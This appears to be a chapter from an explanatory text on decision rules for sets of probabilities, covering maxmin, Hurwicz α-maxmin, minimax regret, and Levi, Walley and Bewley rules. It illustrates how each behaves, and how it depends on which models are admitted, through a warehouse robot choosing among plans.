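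Uncertainty aversion is a doubtful description of how people choose. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi cite examples by the economist Mark Machina in which choices that clearly show a dislike of ambiguity violate the axiom, and people have made those choices in experiments. The axiom also requires a uniform attitude toward ambiguity, but experiments have found the same person avoiding it in some problems and seeking it in others. These findings count against the maxmin rule as an account of human behavior, but they matter less to someone deciding how a machine should choose.

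### How the axioms produce a set

The proof first finds a number for each act, and then finds distributions that explain the numbers.

1. Constant acts are just lotteries. For them, certainty-independence is the same as the full independence axiom, so the standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplies the utility function u.
2. For every act f there is a constant act y that the agent likes exactly as much. This follows mainly from continuity and monotonicity. Let V(f) = u(y).
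3. V depends only on the utility that an act yields in each state. If a is the list of those utilities, we can write the value as I(a). Certainty-independence implies that I(ka) = kI(a) for any positive number k, and that adding a constant c to every entry raises I by exactly c.
4. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). When I(a) = I(b), this follows directly from the axiom applied to an even mixture. When they differ, one adds a constant to the less valuable list until the two are equal, applies the axiom, and then subtracts the constant again.
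5. For any list b, a separation theorem from geometry now supplies a probability distribution P_b with two properties. The expected utility of b under P_b is exactly I(b), and the expected utility of every other list a under P_b is at least I(a).
6. Let C be the smallest closed and convex set that contains all these distributions. No member of C gives any act an expected utility below its value, and at least one member gives exactly that value. The value is therefore the minimum over C.

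The geometry in step 5 can be drawn for two states by plotting each plan as a point, with its utility x under M1 on the horizontal axis and its utility y under M2 on the vertical axis. An expected utility maximiser's equally good plans lie on a straight line whose slope gives p. For a maxmin agent with p between 0.2 and 0.6, the plans exactly as good as Safe lie on two line segments that meet in a corner at (40, 40). Where x is larger than y, the segment follows 0.2x + 0.8y = 40. Where y is larger, it follows 0.6x + 0.4y = 40. The better plans lie above both. The straight lines that touch the corner without cutting into the region of better plans are exactly the lines px + (1 − p)y = 40 with p between 0.2 and 0.6. In general, the credal set consists of the probabilities given by the slopes of all such lines.

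To see why C is unique, suppose that two different sets, C1 and C2, represented the same preferences. One of them, say C1, would have a member P1 that the other lacks. By the separation theorem, some act f has a lower expected utility under P1 than under every member of C2, so f has a lower value under C1 than under C2. But the agent likes f exactly as much as some constant act y, which has the value u(y) under both sets. So f must also have the value u(y) under both sets, which is a contradiction.

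### What the set represents

In this theorem, the credal set comes from the agent's preferences. With two states, two questions are enough to find it. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a sure 20 and a bet worth 100 if M1 is right, and between a sure 40 and a bet worth 100 if M2 is right. Then the lowest value of p is 0.2 and the lowest value of 1 − p is 0.4, so the highest value of p is 0.6 and the set runs from 0.2 to 0.6.

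The agent may have evidence that p lies between 0.2 and 0.6, or it may have no evidence and consider values outside this range too far-fetched to worry about. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, point out that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does not determine which explanation is right, because the agent's information appears only in the motivation for the theory. The set combines what the agent knows with how cautious it is.

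Ghirardato and colleagues try to separate the ambiguity an agent perceives from its attitude toward that ambiguity, using preferences alone. They call f unambiguously preferred to g if the agent still likes f at least as much after mixing both with any third act, constant or not, so that no opportunity for hedging can overturn the ranking. They prove that this holds exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every distribution in a certain set, which they interpret as the ambiguity the agent perceives. For a maxmin agent, this is the same set C that Gilboa and Schmeidler derive. By this measure, a maxmin agent is as averse to ambiguity as an agent that perceives the same ambiguity can be.

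Ghirardato and Siniscalchi extend this approach to preferences that violate both certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. They look for a minimal closed and convex set of distributions such that the agent ranks f at least as high as g whenever f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every distribution in the set.

The approach has acknowledged limits. It cannot distinguish someone who notices that information is missing but disregards the gap from someone who has a definite probability. It also treats every violation of independence as a response to ambiguity. Many of Halevy's subjects mispriced urns whose odds they could have calculated, and a set of probabilities derived from such choices would partly reflect those mistakes.

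Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) instead start with two rankings. The first contains only the preferences that the agent could convince others are right, and it may leave many pairs of acts unranked. The second contains preferences that others could not convince the agent are wrong, and it is complete because the agent has to choose something. Under their axioms, the first ranking places f at least as high as g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set. They also assume that the second ranking never contradicts the first, and that the agent chooses a constant act over an uncertain one unless the first ranking places the uncertain act at least as high. The second ranking must then be maxmin expected utility with the same set.

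For the robot with p between 0.2 and 0.6, Mixed is better than Safe for most values of p but worse when p is below 0.25. Nobody can therefore prove that Mixed is at least as good, so the agent takes Safe. Gilboa and colleagues admit that this assumption is demanding and that, as a rule for "hard evidence", it is as extreme as critics of maxmin have said.

### When the set is given

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues include the agent's information in the theory. The agent learns that the true distribution lies in a set P, and it ranks pairs made up of a set and an act, so it can compare the same bet under better and worse information. With axioms close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, the agent evaluates each pair by the lowest expected utility over a set φ(P). Two further axioms ensure that φ(P) is part of P. First, an agent that knows the exact distribution cares only about the resulting probability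 of each outcome. Second, if f is at least as good as g under each distribution in P taken separately, it is at least as good under P as a whole. P represents the information, and φ represents the agent's caution. An agent that selects a single distribution maximises expected utility, and an agent that keeps all of P is as pessimistic as it can be.

With some additional axioms, the selection takes a simple form. The agent finds the centre of P and shrinks the set towards it by a fixed proportion, which gives

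V(P, f) = ε × (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre of P),

where ε runs from 0 for no caution to 1 for full caution. For an interval the centre is the midpoint. If the robot's designers know only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the midpoint is 0.4. With ε = 1 the robot chooses Safe, as before. With ε = 0.5 it uses the range from 0.3 to 0.5, which gives Bold 30, Mixed 42 and Safe 40, so it chooses Mixed. The switch happens at ε = 0.75.

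Ellsberg suggested this formula, and a little caution is enough to produce the preferences he described. The centre of the set for the three-colour urn gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so any ε above 0 puts f1 ahead of f2 and f4 ahead of f3. Full caution (ε = 1) would make a bet on Halevy's unknown urn worthless, since the urn might contain no winning balls. His subjects on average priced that bet only 17% to 20% below a bet on the known urn. If we treat their prices as utilities, this corresponds to an ε of about 0.2.

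A more cautious agent uses a larger part of P, but this does not mean that agents always prefer smaller sets. *Decision making with imprecise probabilistic information* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2004), an earlier paper on the same idea, compares an urn known to hold 1 white ball and 99 black ones with an urn the player knows nothing about. The information about the first urn is more precise, but someone betting on white would sensibly choose the second. The paper's claim that agents prefer precision therefore applies only to sets with the same centre.

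This model describes an AI planner better than Gilboa and Schmeidler's does. When designers give a planner several world models that fit the data, those models make up the set P, and the planner has no earlier preferences from which to derive a different set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows only that an agent with certain preferences acts as if it took the minimum over some set, which could be much smaller than P, so the theorem does not justify taking the minimum over all of P. They also mention an interpretation in which C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem and the rule becomes Wald's, but then the agent's full caution is an assumption.

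Designers therefore have to decide both what to include in the set and how cautious to be about it. If they add unlikely models to be safe and then plan for the worst model, they are being cautious twice. The 2004 paper makes the related point that applying maxmin to everything climate science leaves open would give every society the same conservative climate policy, however much or little it minded uncertainty. One way to moderate the rule is to shrink the set, and another is to grade its members by plausibility instead of just including or excluding them.

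### Weighing the worst case against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a different compromise in 1951. His rule, as extended to sets of probabilities, scores an act by

α × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over C),

where α measures pessimism. Setting α = 1 gives maxmin. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports a suggestion by Thomas Strat that α is the agent's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly.

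For the robot with p between 0.2 and 0.6, Bold scores 60 − 40α, Mixed scores 54 − 16α and Safe scores 40. Bold is best if α is below 0.25, Safe is best if α is above 0.875, and Mixed is best in between. The rule can violate the uncertainty aversion axiom. The acts f and g are each worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other. If the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, each act scores 1 − α and an even mixture of the two scores 1/2, so an agent with α below 1/2 prefers either act to the mixture. The rule can therefore describe people who sometimes seek ambiguity.

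The parameter α is hard to interpret because the same preferences can come from a small set with a high α or a larger set with a more moderate one, as Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) show in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*. For example, an agent with α = 3/4 and p between 0.2 and 0.6 scores Bold at 30, Mixed at 42 and Safe at 40. A full maxmin agent with p between 0.3 and 0.5 gives them the same scores, and no choice between plans could distinguish the two agents.

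The difference can appear once the agents learn something. Suppose the robot's tyres hold in the test on the wet patch, an outcome with probability 0.9 under M1 and 0.3 under M2. If each agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, Bold is worth about 53 to the Hurwicz agent and 56 to the maxmin agent. Frick and colleagues solve the problem by also using the agent's provable preferences, which determine the set, so α measures only caution. The problem doesn't arise when designers supply the set.

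Frick and colleagues knew of no axioms that characterised the Hurwicz rule for arbitrary sets using only choices between acts, but a 2023 paper by Lorenz Hartmann, cited in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024), has since provided some. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) finds that, for sets defined by constraints on the probabilities, the rule is computationally harder to apply than maxmin when α is strictly between 0 and 1. For an AI planner, the main drawback is the weight the rule puts on the best case, because a single overoptimistic model is enough to raise a bad plan's score.

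## Minimax regret and the other rules for sets of probabilities

Maxmin expected utility scores each plan on its own results, so a plan can win by doing slightly better in a situation that is bad whatever the agent does. In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) give an example with two states and no probabilities. One act yields 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good state, and the other yields 1 and 10. Maxmin selects the second act, which gives up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. Minimax regret, the main rival to maxmin, selects the first because it compares each act with the best the agent could have done in the same state.

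### Regret in each state

The menu is the set of acts the agent can choose from. For an act f in a menu M, the regret in state s is

reg(f, s) = (highest u(g(s)) for any g in M) − u(f(s)).

The minimax regret rule is to choose the act whose largest regret across the states is smallest. The economist Jürg Niehans proposed it, as did Savage in a 1951 paper. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, preferred the word "loss" because "regret" suggests an emotion and wrongly implies that the agent will find out what it missed.

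For the warehouse robot, the best available utility is 100 if M1 is right (from Bold) and 40 if M2 is right (from Safe).

| Plan | Regret if M1 is right | Regret if M2 is right | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Safe | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The rule picks Mixed. Maxmin picks Safe when p can be anything from 0 to 1. Choosing Safe over Mixed gains 10 points if the tyres slip and loses 30 if they grip.

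The robot can do better still if it can choose its plan by lottery. A lottery that picks Bold with probability one third and Mixed with probability two thirds has an expected regret of 20 under either model. No lottery over the three plans has a lower maximum expected regret. At p = 0.5 the expected regrets of Bold, Mixed and Safe are 20, 20 and 30, so every lottery has an expected regret of at least 20 there, and therefore at least 20 under one of the models. But the 20 is an average over the draw, and a robot that draws Bold could still have a regret of 40.

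### Regret over a credal set

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe the standard extension to a credal set C, in which the agent minimises

max over P in C of [P(s₁) × reg(f, s₁) + P(s₂) × reg(f, s₂) + …].

If C contains a single distribution, this is the same as maximising expected utility, because the expected value of the benchmark is the same for every act and cancels. If C contains every distribution, it is the same as comparing acts by their largest regret in any single state. Halpern and Leung's own rule also gives each distribution a weight. The robot's choices under the two rules are as follows.

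| Range of p | Bold's largest expected regret | Mixed's | Safe's | Minimax regret | Maxmin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 40 | 30 | 60 | Mixed | Safe |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 32 | 22 | 36 | Mixed | Safe |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 24 | 28 | 54 | Bold | Mixed |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 16 | 28 | 54 | Bold | Bold |

Both ends of the range now matter, because Bold's regret is largest at the lowest admissible p, while the regrets of Mixed and Safe are largest at the highest.

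Savage thought that the usual complaint about worst-case rules, that they are far too pessimistic, applies to maxmin and not to minimax regret. One of his examples comes from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. An agent watches n tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, θ, could be anything. The agent then names a number x between 0 and 1, and pays a fine of (1 − x)² if the next toss is heads or x² if it is tails. The expected fine works out as

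(x − θ)² + θ(1 − θ).

Naming 1/2 gives a loss of exactly 1/4 whatever θ is, and any other policy has an expected loss above 1/4 if the coin is fair. So the maxmin agent names 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row. But even someone who knew θ would incur the loss in the second term. Regret leaves that term out, and the minimax regret agent names the observed share of heads, moved slightly towards 1/2. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, it names about 0.77.

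Savage was not satisfied with this answer either. After 100,000 tosses, the small correction towards 1/2 beats the plain observed share by less than 1% if θ is within about 0.04 of 1/2, and does worse everywhere else. Few people would accept the correction unless they already believed the coin was nearly fair. Savage concluded that minimax regret was at best a rule of thumb, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

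### An unused plan that changes the choice

Suppose the designers add a fourth plan, Slide, in which the robot pushes the crates so they glide across the wet floor. Slide is worth 0 if the floor grips and 100 if it is slippery. The best available utility under M2 rises from 40 to 100, which changes the regret of every plan.

| Plan | Utility under M1, M2 | Largest regret with three plans | Largest regret with four plans |
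| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 100, 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Mixed | 70, 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Safe | 40, 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Slide | 0, 100 | – | 100 |

The robot does not take Slide, but it switches from Mixed to Safe, the plan it liked least before. Maxmin recommends Safe with or without Slide on the menu. (If the robot could draw lots, an even chance of Bold and Slide would cut the largest expected regret to 50, so it might well use the new plan. Savage showed that the problem can still arise with lotteries, in other examples.)

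An extra option can also make the agent bolder. In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake or ten. It can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or stop to count the broken ones. Under minimax regret, it stops to count. If it is also offered a gamble with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, it rejects the gamble but carries on without counting.

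These reversals violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the ranking of the existing options. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Savage compared the agent to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have duck instead of chicken. He replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best act. He also suggested reading it as a rule for groups. A banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken might reasonably compromise on duck after hearing that goose was also available.

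### What each rule keeps and gives up

Maxmin satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives because each act's score depends on that act alone, but it satisfies the independence axiom only for mixtures with constant acts. Minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but satisfies the independence axiom when the agent mixes every act on the menu with the same act h. If h has weight 1 − α, the benchmark in each state is mixed with h in the same way as the acts, so every regret is multiplied by α and the ranking stays the same.

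| Condition | Expected utility | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete ranking of a given menu, with no cycles | yes | yes | yes |
| An act that is better in every state is better | yes | yes | yes |
| A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixing every act with the same act preserves the ranking | yes | only for constant acts | yes |
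| Adding an option preserves the ranking of the others | yes | yes | only if the new option is not the sole best in any state |

The mathematician John Milnor studied such conditions for choices without any probabilities, in a memorandum (Milnor (1951), *Games Against Nature*) and then in a paper of 1954. Puppe and Schlag build on his results. They assume continuity and the first three conditions in the table. They also assume that relabelling states or listing the same state twice makes no difference, and that the payoffs possible in different states overlap. Under these assumptions, maxmin is the only rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and certainty-independence, and minimax regret is the only one that satisfies full independence and the weaker menu condition in the last row.

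The economist Jörg Stoye (2011) compares the rules in a setting closer to the planner's problem, where an agent has several models of the world, each of which gives probabilities for events, but has no probabilities for the models themselves. Independence is again the axiom that selects minimax regret over maxmin. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye 2011) also uses failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives to define how much ambiguity an agent perceives. This makes sense for a regret minimiser, because with a single distribution it would maximise expected utility, and an option it didn't choose would never affect its choice.

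Because minimax regret satisfies full independence, it does not explain the well-known choices people make under ambiguity. In the three-colour urn, an agent who chooses f1 (black) over f2 (red) regrets it if the ball is red, which has a probability of up to 2/3. An agent who chooses f2 regrets it if the ball is black, which has a probability of 1/3. The rule therefore favours f2, the ambiguous bet. It also favours f4 over f3. These two choices obey the sure-thing principle, but most people choose differently. Minimax regret limits how much the agent can expect to miss out on, and that can favour a bet with unknown odds.

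Breaking an axiom is not enough to disqualify a rule, because some reasonable-looking conditions cannot all hold together. Gustafsson (2022) proves this in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* with three options whose outcomes depend on which of three states obtains. The agent knows nothing about the probabilities of the states. Across them, x yields (2, 1, 1), y yields (1, 2, 2) and z yields (2, 2, 1).

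1. In a problem with only two states, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good by symmetry. Splitting the second state into two identical ones turns them into x and y. If such a split makes no difference, x and y are equally good.
2. Swapping the first and third states turns y into z, so y and z are equally good by symmetry.
3. If the rest of the menu makes no difference and equally good options form a consistent ranking, x and z are equally good.
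4. But z is at least as good as x in every state and better in the second, so z should be better.

Maxmin violates the principle used in the last step, since it scores all three options at 1. Minimax regret violates both that principle and independence from the menu. Breaking ties in favour of an option that is never worse and sometimes better fixes the first problem for either rule, but it doesn't remove menu dependence. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight desirable properties and noted that none of the common rules has them all. A repeated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only in problems that meet certain conditions.

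### Whether the menu should matter

A defender of minimax regret can argue that the menu should matter if the agent aims to limit lost opportunity. With three plans, a robot that takes Mixed on a slippery floor misses out on 10 points. Once Slide is also available, it misses out on 70, even though the crates arrive in the same condition. Someone who has to justify a decision afterwards, such as a doctor choosing between treatments, will often have to compare it with what else was possible.

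But utilities are supposed to include everything the agent cares about already. If missing an opportunity is bad in itself, because a client will complain or a manager will be disappointed, then the outcomes should have lower utilities and no special rule is needed. Otherwise, it is hard to see why Slide should count against Mixed, since Mixed has the same outcomes as before. The case for minimax regret is therefore stronger for people who answer to others than for a warehouse robot. For the robot, the remaining argument is the practical one from Puppe and Schlag's example, that the rule avoids giving up a large gain in one state for a trivial gain in another.

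### When a search writes the menu

Menu dependence is a more serious problem for an AI planner than for someone with a short, fixed list of options, because the planner's menu is whatever candidates its search happens to sample. Under minimax regret, two runs with different random samples could rank the same two plans in opposite orders. Scores from an early round of the search also go out of date when a later round finds a plan that does better than all the earlier ones under one of the models.

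Plans whose value a model overstates are the most likely to set a new record under that model. Suppose the search starts from the original three plans and finds a fourth, which M1 rates at 130 because of a prediction error. M2 rates it at −50 because it would smash the crates. Its largest regret is 90, so the robot rejects it. But the plan has raised the benchmark under M1 to 130, and the largest regrets are now 40 for Bold, 60 for Mixed and 90 for Safe. The robot therefore switches from Mixed to Bold because of a rejected plan whose predicted success could never happen. Under maxmin, the bad plan scores −50 and doesn't change the other plans' scores.

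One way to avoid this is to separate the menu an agent chooses from and the menu it uses to calculate regret, as Halpern and Leung (2015) do in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. Designers could fix the second menu in advance, for instance as a short list of plans they have checked. If that list is the original three plans, the faulty plan still has a shortfall of 90 under M2 but no longer changes the other plans' scores. But the rule then limits only the opportunities lost relative to the list, and the designers have to decide what goes on it.

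The distinction also matters for planners that replan after every step. Once the robot has reached the wet floor, the detour may no longer be available. If the robot drops Safe from the menu, the best utility under M2 falls to 30, and Bold and Mixed tie with a largest regret of 30 each, although Mixed was clearly ahead at the start. Keeping Safe in the reference menu preserves the original ranking. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that keeps forgone plans in its reference menu never reverses its preferences as long as it learns nothing new. The usual objection is that an agent should not care about options it no longer has.

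### Rules that leave plans unranked

Maxmin and minimax regret rank every pair of plans on a given menu. Some philosophers and statisticians think an agent should not have to do this when the evidence does not settle which plan is better, and they propose rules that only eliminate plans.

Under Isaac Levi's rule, a plan is E-admissible if it maximizes expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. The statistician Peter Walley's rule, maximality, eliminates a plan only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

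In the economist Truman Bewley's theory, one plan is better than another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution. Bewley added the assumption that the agent keeps its current plan, the status quo, unless an alternative is better in this sense. The three rules give the following results for the original three plans.

| Range of p | E-admissible | Maximal | Bewley's rule, if the status quo is Safe |
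| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | all three | all three | stay with Safe |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | all three | all three | stay with Safe |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | Bold, Mixed | Bold, Mixed | change to Mixed |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Bold | Bold | change to Bold |

With p between 0.2 and 0.6, neither Levi's rule nor Walley's narrows the choice. Under Bewley's rule, the robot keeps taking the detour, but only because it was already doing so. A robot that had always crossed at full speed would keep doing that on the same evidence. Where there is no status quo, Bewley's rule doesn't narrow the choice either.

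Levi's and Walley's rules disagree about Safe when Slide joins the menu and p can be anything from 0 to 1. Levi's rule eliminates Safe, which has an expected utility of 40, because either Bold or Slide has an expected utility of at least 50 whatever p is. Walley's rule keeps Safe because no single plan beats it for every p: Bold does so only when p is above 0.4, Slide only when p is below 0.6, and Mixed only when p is above 0.25. Both maxmin and minimax regret recommend Safe here. An agent that can draw lots has a good reason to side with Levi, because an even chance of Bold and Slide has an expected utility of 50 under either model, compared with 40 for Safe. Without lotteries, Walley's reply is that the agent has no particular plan to take in Safe's place.

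Adding a plan can remove others from Levi's list or Walley's, but it can never bring back a plan that was already excluded. Both rules improve on minimax regret in this respect, but the advantage can disappear once the agent has to choose from the list. Levi suggested choosing the E-admissible option with the best worst outcome. With three plans, the agent chooses Safe. Adding Slide makes Safe no longer E-admissible, so the agent chooses Mixed instead, and a plan the agent doesn't use has again changed the decision.

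A machine has to act, so designers who start from a set of probabilities usually need a rule for choosing an action. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, train a system that predicts a credal set for each input, then use a form of maxmin to reduce the set to one distribution before deciding.

Bewley's rule could also suit a planner that has a trusted default. If the planner replaces its current plan only when every model predicts an improvement, then after any number of replacements every model rates the final plan above the default. The planner will reject a plan that looks better only because of an error in M1. But it will also reject good plans whenever one model fails to predict an improvement, and it can still adopt a bad plan if all the models share an error.

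## Dependence on how the set of models is drawn

Every decision rule for sets of probabilities requires someone to choose the set. Critics object that this choice replaces the choice of a prior (a single starting distribution) and is subject to fewer constraints. An agent with a credal set states only which distributions it admits, not how likely each model is, as a prior would require. Maxmin then treats all the admitted distributions equally, as Formenti points out, and excludes the rest.

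### One far-fetched model

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot add a third model, M3, in which the gripper fails and the crates never arrive. No plan achieves anything under M3, but slower plans waste more battery.

| Plan | M1 | M2 | M3 | Lowest utility without M3 | Lowest utility with M3 | Largest regret, with or without M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
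| Mixed | 70 | 30 | −5 | 30 | −5 | 30 |
| Safe | 40 | 40 | −10 | 40 | −10 | 60 |

If the set contains every distribution over the models, adding M3 switches maxmin's choice from Safe to Bold, however improbable M3 is. The designers added M3 as a precaution, but the robot now speeds across a wet floor to save some battery in a case where the delivery fails anyway.

Minimax regret still selects Mixed, because every plan comes within 10 points of the best one under M3. But other far-fetched models can change the result. If the designers instead add M4, in which the wet floor is about to collapse, Bold and Mixed yield 0 while Safe yields 100. The largest regrets are then 100 for both Bold and Mixed and 60 for Safe, so the robot switches to Safe.

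A least favourable prior is a distribution in the set under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. Here that utility is 0, and it occurs only if M1 has probability 0 and M3 has probability at least 6/7. Bold is a best plan under any such prior, so under maxmin the robot acts as though its gripper were very likely to fail.

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, recommends this sort of check. Sims regards maxmin as a shortcut for generating a prior, which the agent should compare with its actual beliefs and discard if it makes no sense. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, ran a similar check with four models that the European Central Bank uses to analyse policy. They worked out which priors would justify the minimax policy and found that these put heavy weight on one model. Even so, the policy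 reduced expected performance only moderately.

A defender of maxmin can reply that the designers should never have included a distribution that is certain of M3. If they are confident that M3's probability is at most δ, the set should contain only distributions that respect this limit. The lowest expected utilities are then 40 − 50δ for Safe, 30 − 35δ for Mixed and 0 for Bold, so Safe's is the highest whenever δ is below 2/3. With a limit of 1%, Safe's is 39.5 and the choice doesn't change. This is a good reply, but the limit is itself a judgement of probability, and a planner that only takes each plan's lowest score over a list of models cannot use it.

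### Which models to admit

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, explains why the evidence usually does not determine the set. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn a million times, replacing it each time, and half the draws are black. Strictly speaking, this evidence rules out only the distributions that make black certain or impossible. A maxmin agent that kept all the others would still value a bet on black at almost nothing. Someone therefore has to narrow the set, and how far depends on how cautious they want to be as well as on the strength of the evidence.

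Statisticians often use a cut-off. Löhr and colleagues keep every distribution that explains the relevant data at least a fraction α as well as the best-fitting one does. Setting α to 1 leaves only the best estimate, while an α close to 0 admits nearly everything. In their method, the set is a ball around the best estimate with radius

log(1/α) / e,

where e measures how much similar training data there is. More data shrinks the ball, so the evidence does impose some discipline. But lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the radius, however much data there is. Nor would a cut-off of this kind necessarily remove M3. A model in which the gripper fails for the first time tomorrow can fit all the past data as well as M1 does.

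Designers can also leave out models that matter. Sims criticises economists who applied minimax methods to monetary policy for guarding against small errors in the coefficients of one model while taking for granted the answers to questions he considered more important, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether falling prices could spiral out of a central bank's control. He worried that economists would fill their sets with convenient, uncontroversial deviations, and that talk of robustness would then distract them from the models they had left out.

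Designers sometimes add models to the set for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as to make it rectangular, a property that helps keep plans consistent over time.

### What to average

The utilities in the table may already be averages. Suppose the detour is worth 60 when it is clear and 20 when forklifts block it, and the designers gave Safe a utility of 40 because they consider the two equally likely. Suppose also that their best guess for p, the probability that the tyres grip, is 0.6. Leaving M3 aside, they can choose for each uncertainty whether to average over it or plan for its worst case.

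| Grip | Forklifts | Bold | Mixed | Safe | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| averaged | averaged | 60 | 54 | 40 | Bold |
| averaged | worst case | 60 | 54 | 20 | Bold |
| worst case | averaged | 0 | 30 | 40 | Safe |
| worst case | worst case | 0 | 30 | 20 | Mixed |

Each plan ranks first in at least one row, although the designers have the same information in every row. The earlier recommendation of Safe depended on averaging over the forklifts without mentioning them.

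A natural policy is to average over randomness in the world and plan for the worst case only when the uncertainty comes from ignorance about how the world works. The economist Massimo Marinacci makes this kind of distinction, between physical and epistemic uncertainty, but it is often hard to apply. Hill notes that studies of climate policy use probability distributions from climate science to represent physical uncertainty, but those distributions come from inexact models and sometimes from experts' priors. The same problem arises with the forklifts, which come and go at random, but at a rate the designers may have guessed.

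### Scales and divisions

Designers often build a set from a best estimate and a margin of error, and the result depends on the scale they use. Suppose they describe the wet floor by a crash rate r instead of by M1 and M2. A fast crossing has a utility of 100 if it succeeds and −900 if the robot crashes, so its expected utility is 100 − 1,000r. This is higher than the detour's utility of 40 if r is below 0.06.

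The designers estimate r at 0.02, think it could be as low as 0.004, and want to allow for an equal error in the other direction.

- On the ordinary scale, 0.004 is 0.016 below the estimate, so the upper limit is 0.036. Bold is worth at least 64, and the robot crosses at full speed.
- On a logarithmic scale, 0.004 is a fifth of the estimate, so the upper limit is five times the estimate, or 0.1. Bold's lowest value is 0, and the robot takes the detour.

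Once the designers have fixed the interval, maxmin gives the same answer on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, because the highest rate also has the highest logarithm. Milder rules that use the centre of the interval lack this advantage, because the centre depends on the scale. For the interval from 0.004 to 0.1, the centre is 0.052 on the ordinary scale, which makes Bold worth 48, and 0.02 on the logarithmic scale, which makes it worth 80.

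The division into states causes a similar problem. Splitting M2 into variants with different outcomes can change the worst case, although listing M2 twice cannot. If Mixed is worth 50 on water and 10 on oil, its lowest value is 10, not the average of 30.

Rules that use a centre depend even on how many states there are. Gajdos and colleagues compare a bet on black from an urn of black and white balls with a bet on red from an urn of four colours, where the proportions in both urns are unknown. Under full maxmin, both bets are worth 0. With their caution parameter ε at 0.2 and a prize worth 1, the bet on black is worth 0.4 and the bet on red only 0.2, because the centre gives each colour in an urn equal probability. But someone who described the second urn's colours as just "red" and "not red" would value the bet on red at 0.4 too.

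### Whether priors are any better

Defenders of credal sets reply that priors are just as arbitrary. Savage's axioms permit any value of p, and a prior that treats all models as equally likely changes when somebody splits one of them in two. An even prior also depends on the scale. Spreading probability evenly over crash rates from 0.004 to 0.1 gives an average rate of 0.052, but spreading it evenly over their logarithms gives about 0.03. The worst case over that interval is 0.1 on either scale, so here the set is less arbitrary than the prior.

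The reply shows that a prior can be chosen as badly as a set, but not that a careless choice does equal harm. An agent with a prior can give M3 a probability of one in a million. If p is otherwise 0.2, this lowers Safe's lead over Bold from 20 points to about 19.99997, whereas adding M3 to a set of models without probabilities reverses the maxmin choice.

Whether this makes a set more fragile than a prior depends on how one measures a small change. Moving a probability of δ from some models to others changes a plan's expected utility by at most δ times the gap between its best and worst outcomes. The same limit applies to its maxmin value if every distribution in the old set is within δ of one in the new set, and vice versa. Letting M3 have a probability of up to 1% is a small change in this sense, and it lowers Safe's maxmin value by 0.5 points. Adding a distribution that gives M3 a probability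 of 1 is as large a change as possible. It seems small only because the designers think M3 is improbable, and the set does not represent that judgment.

Small changes in a prior can also change a choice, but the resulting loss in expected utility is small. In Halpern and Leung's cupcake example, the delivery robot goes back for new cupcakes if the probability that ten are broken is 0.51, and carries on if it is 0.49. If the correct probability is 0.51, carrying on lowers the robot's expected utility by 200 points, on a scale from −10,000 to 10,000. By comparison, if p is 0.2 and M3 is negligible, switching from Safe to Bold halves the warehouse robot's expected utility.

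### Degrees instead of membership

Shrinking the whole set towards its centre does not solve the problem of M3. The centre of the set of all distributions over three models gives each model a probability of 1/3. With those probabilities, Bold is worth 33, Mixed 32 and Safe 23. Bold is best both at the centre and in the worst case, so it is best at every degree of caution in between. A solution has to treat M3 differently from M1 and M2.

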